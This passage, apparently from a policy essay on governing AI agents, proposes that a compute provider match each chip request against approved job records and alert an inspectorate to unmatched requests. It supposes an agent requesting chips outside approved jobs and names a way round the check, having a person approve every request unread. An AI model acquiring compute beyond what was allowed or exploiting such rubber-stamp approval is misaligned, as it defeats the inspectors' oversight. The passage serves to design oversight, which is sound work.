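A rule about agents would need a trigger based on the job records. The provider's control plane could compare every request for chips with the list of approved jobs and alert the inspectorate to any request without a match. In the worked case, the alert would come from State B within seconds of the agent's request, and the provider would preserve the records before any council had met. The provider would have to run this check on its own customers, and the developer could still defeat it by having a person approve every request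 without reading it.
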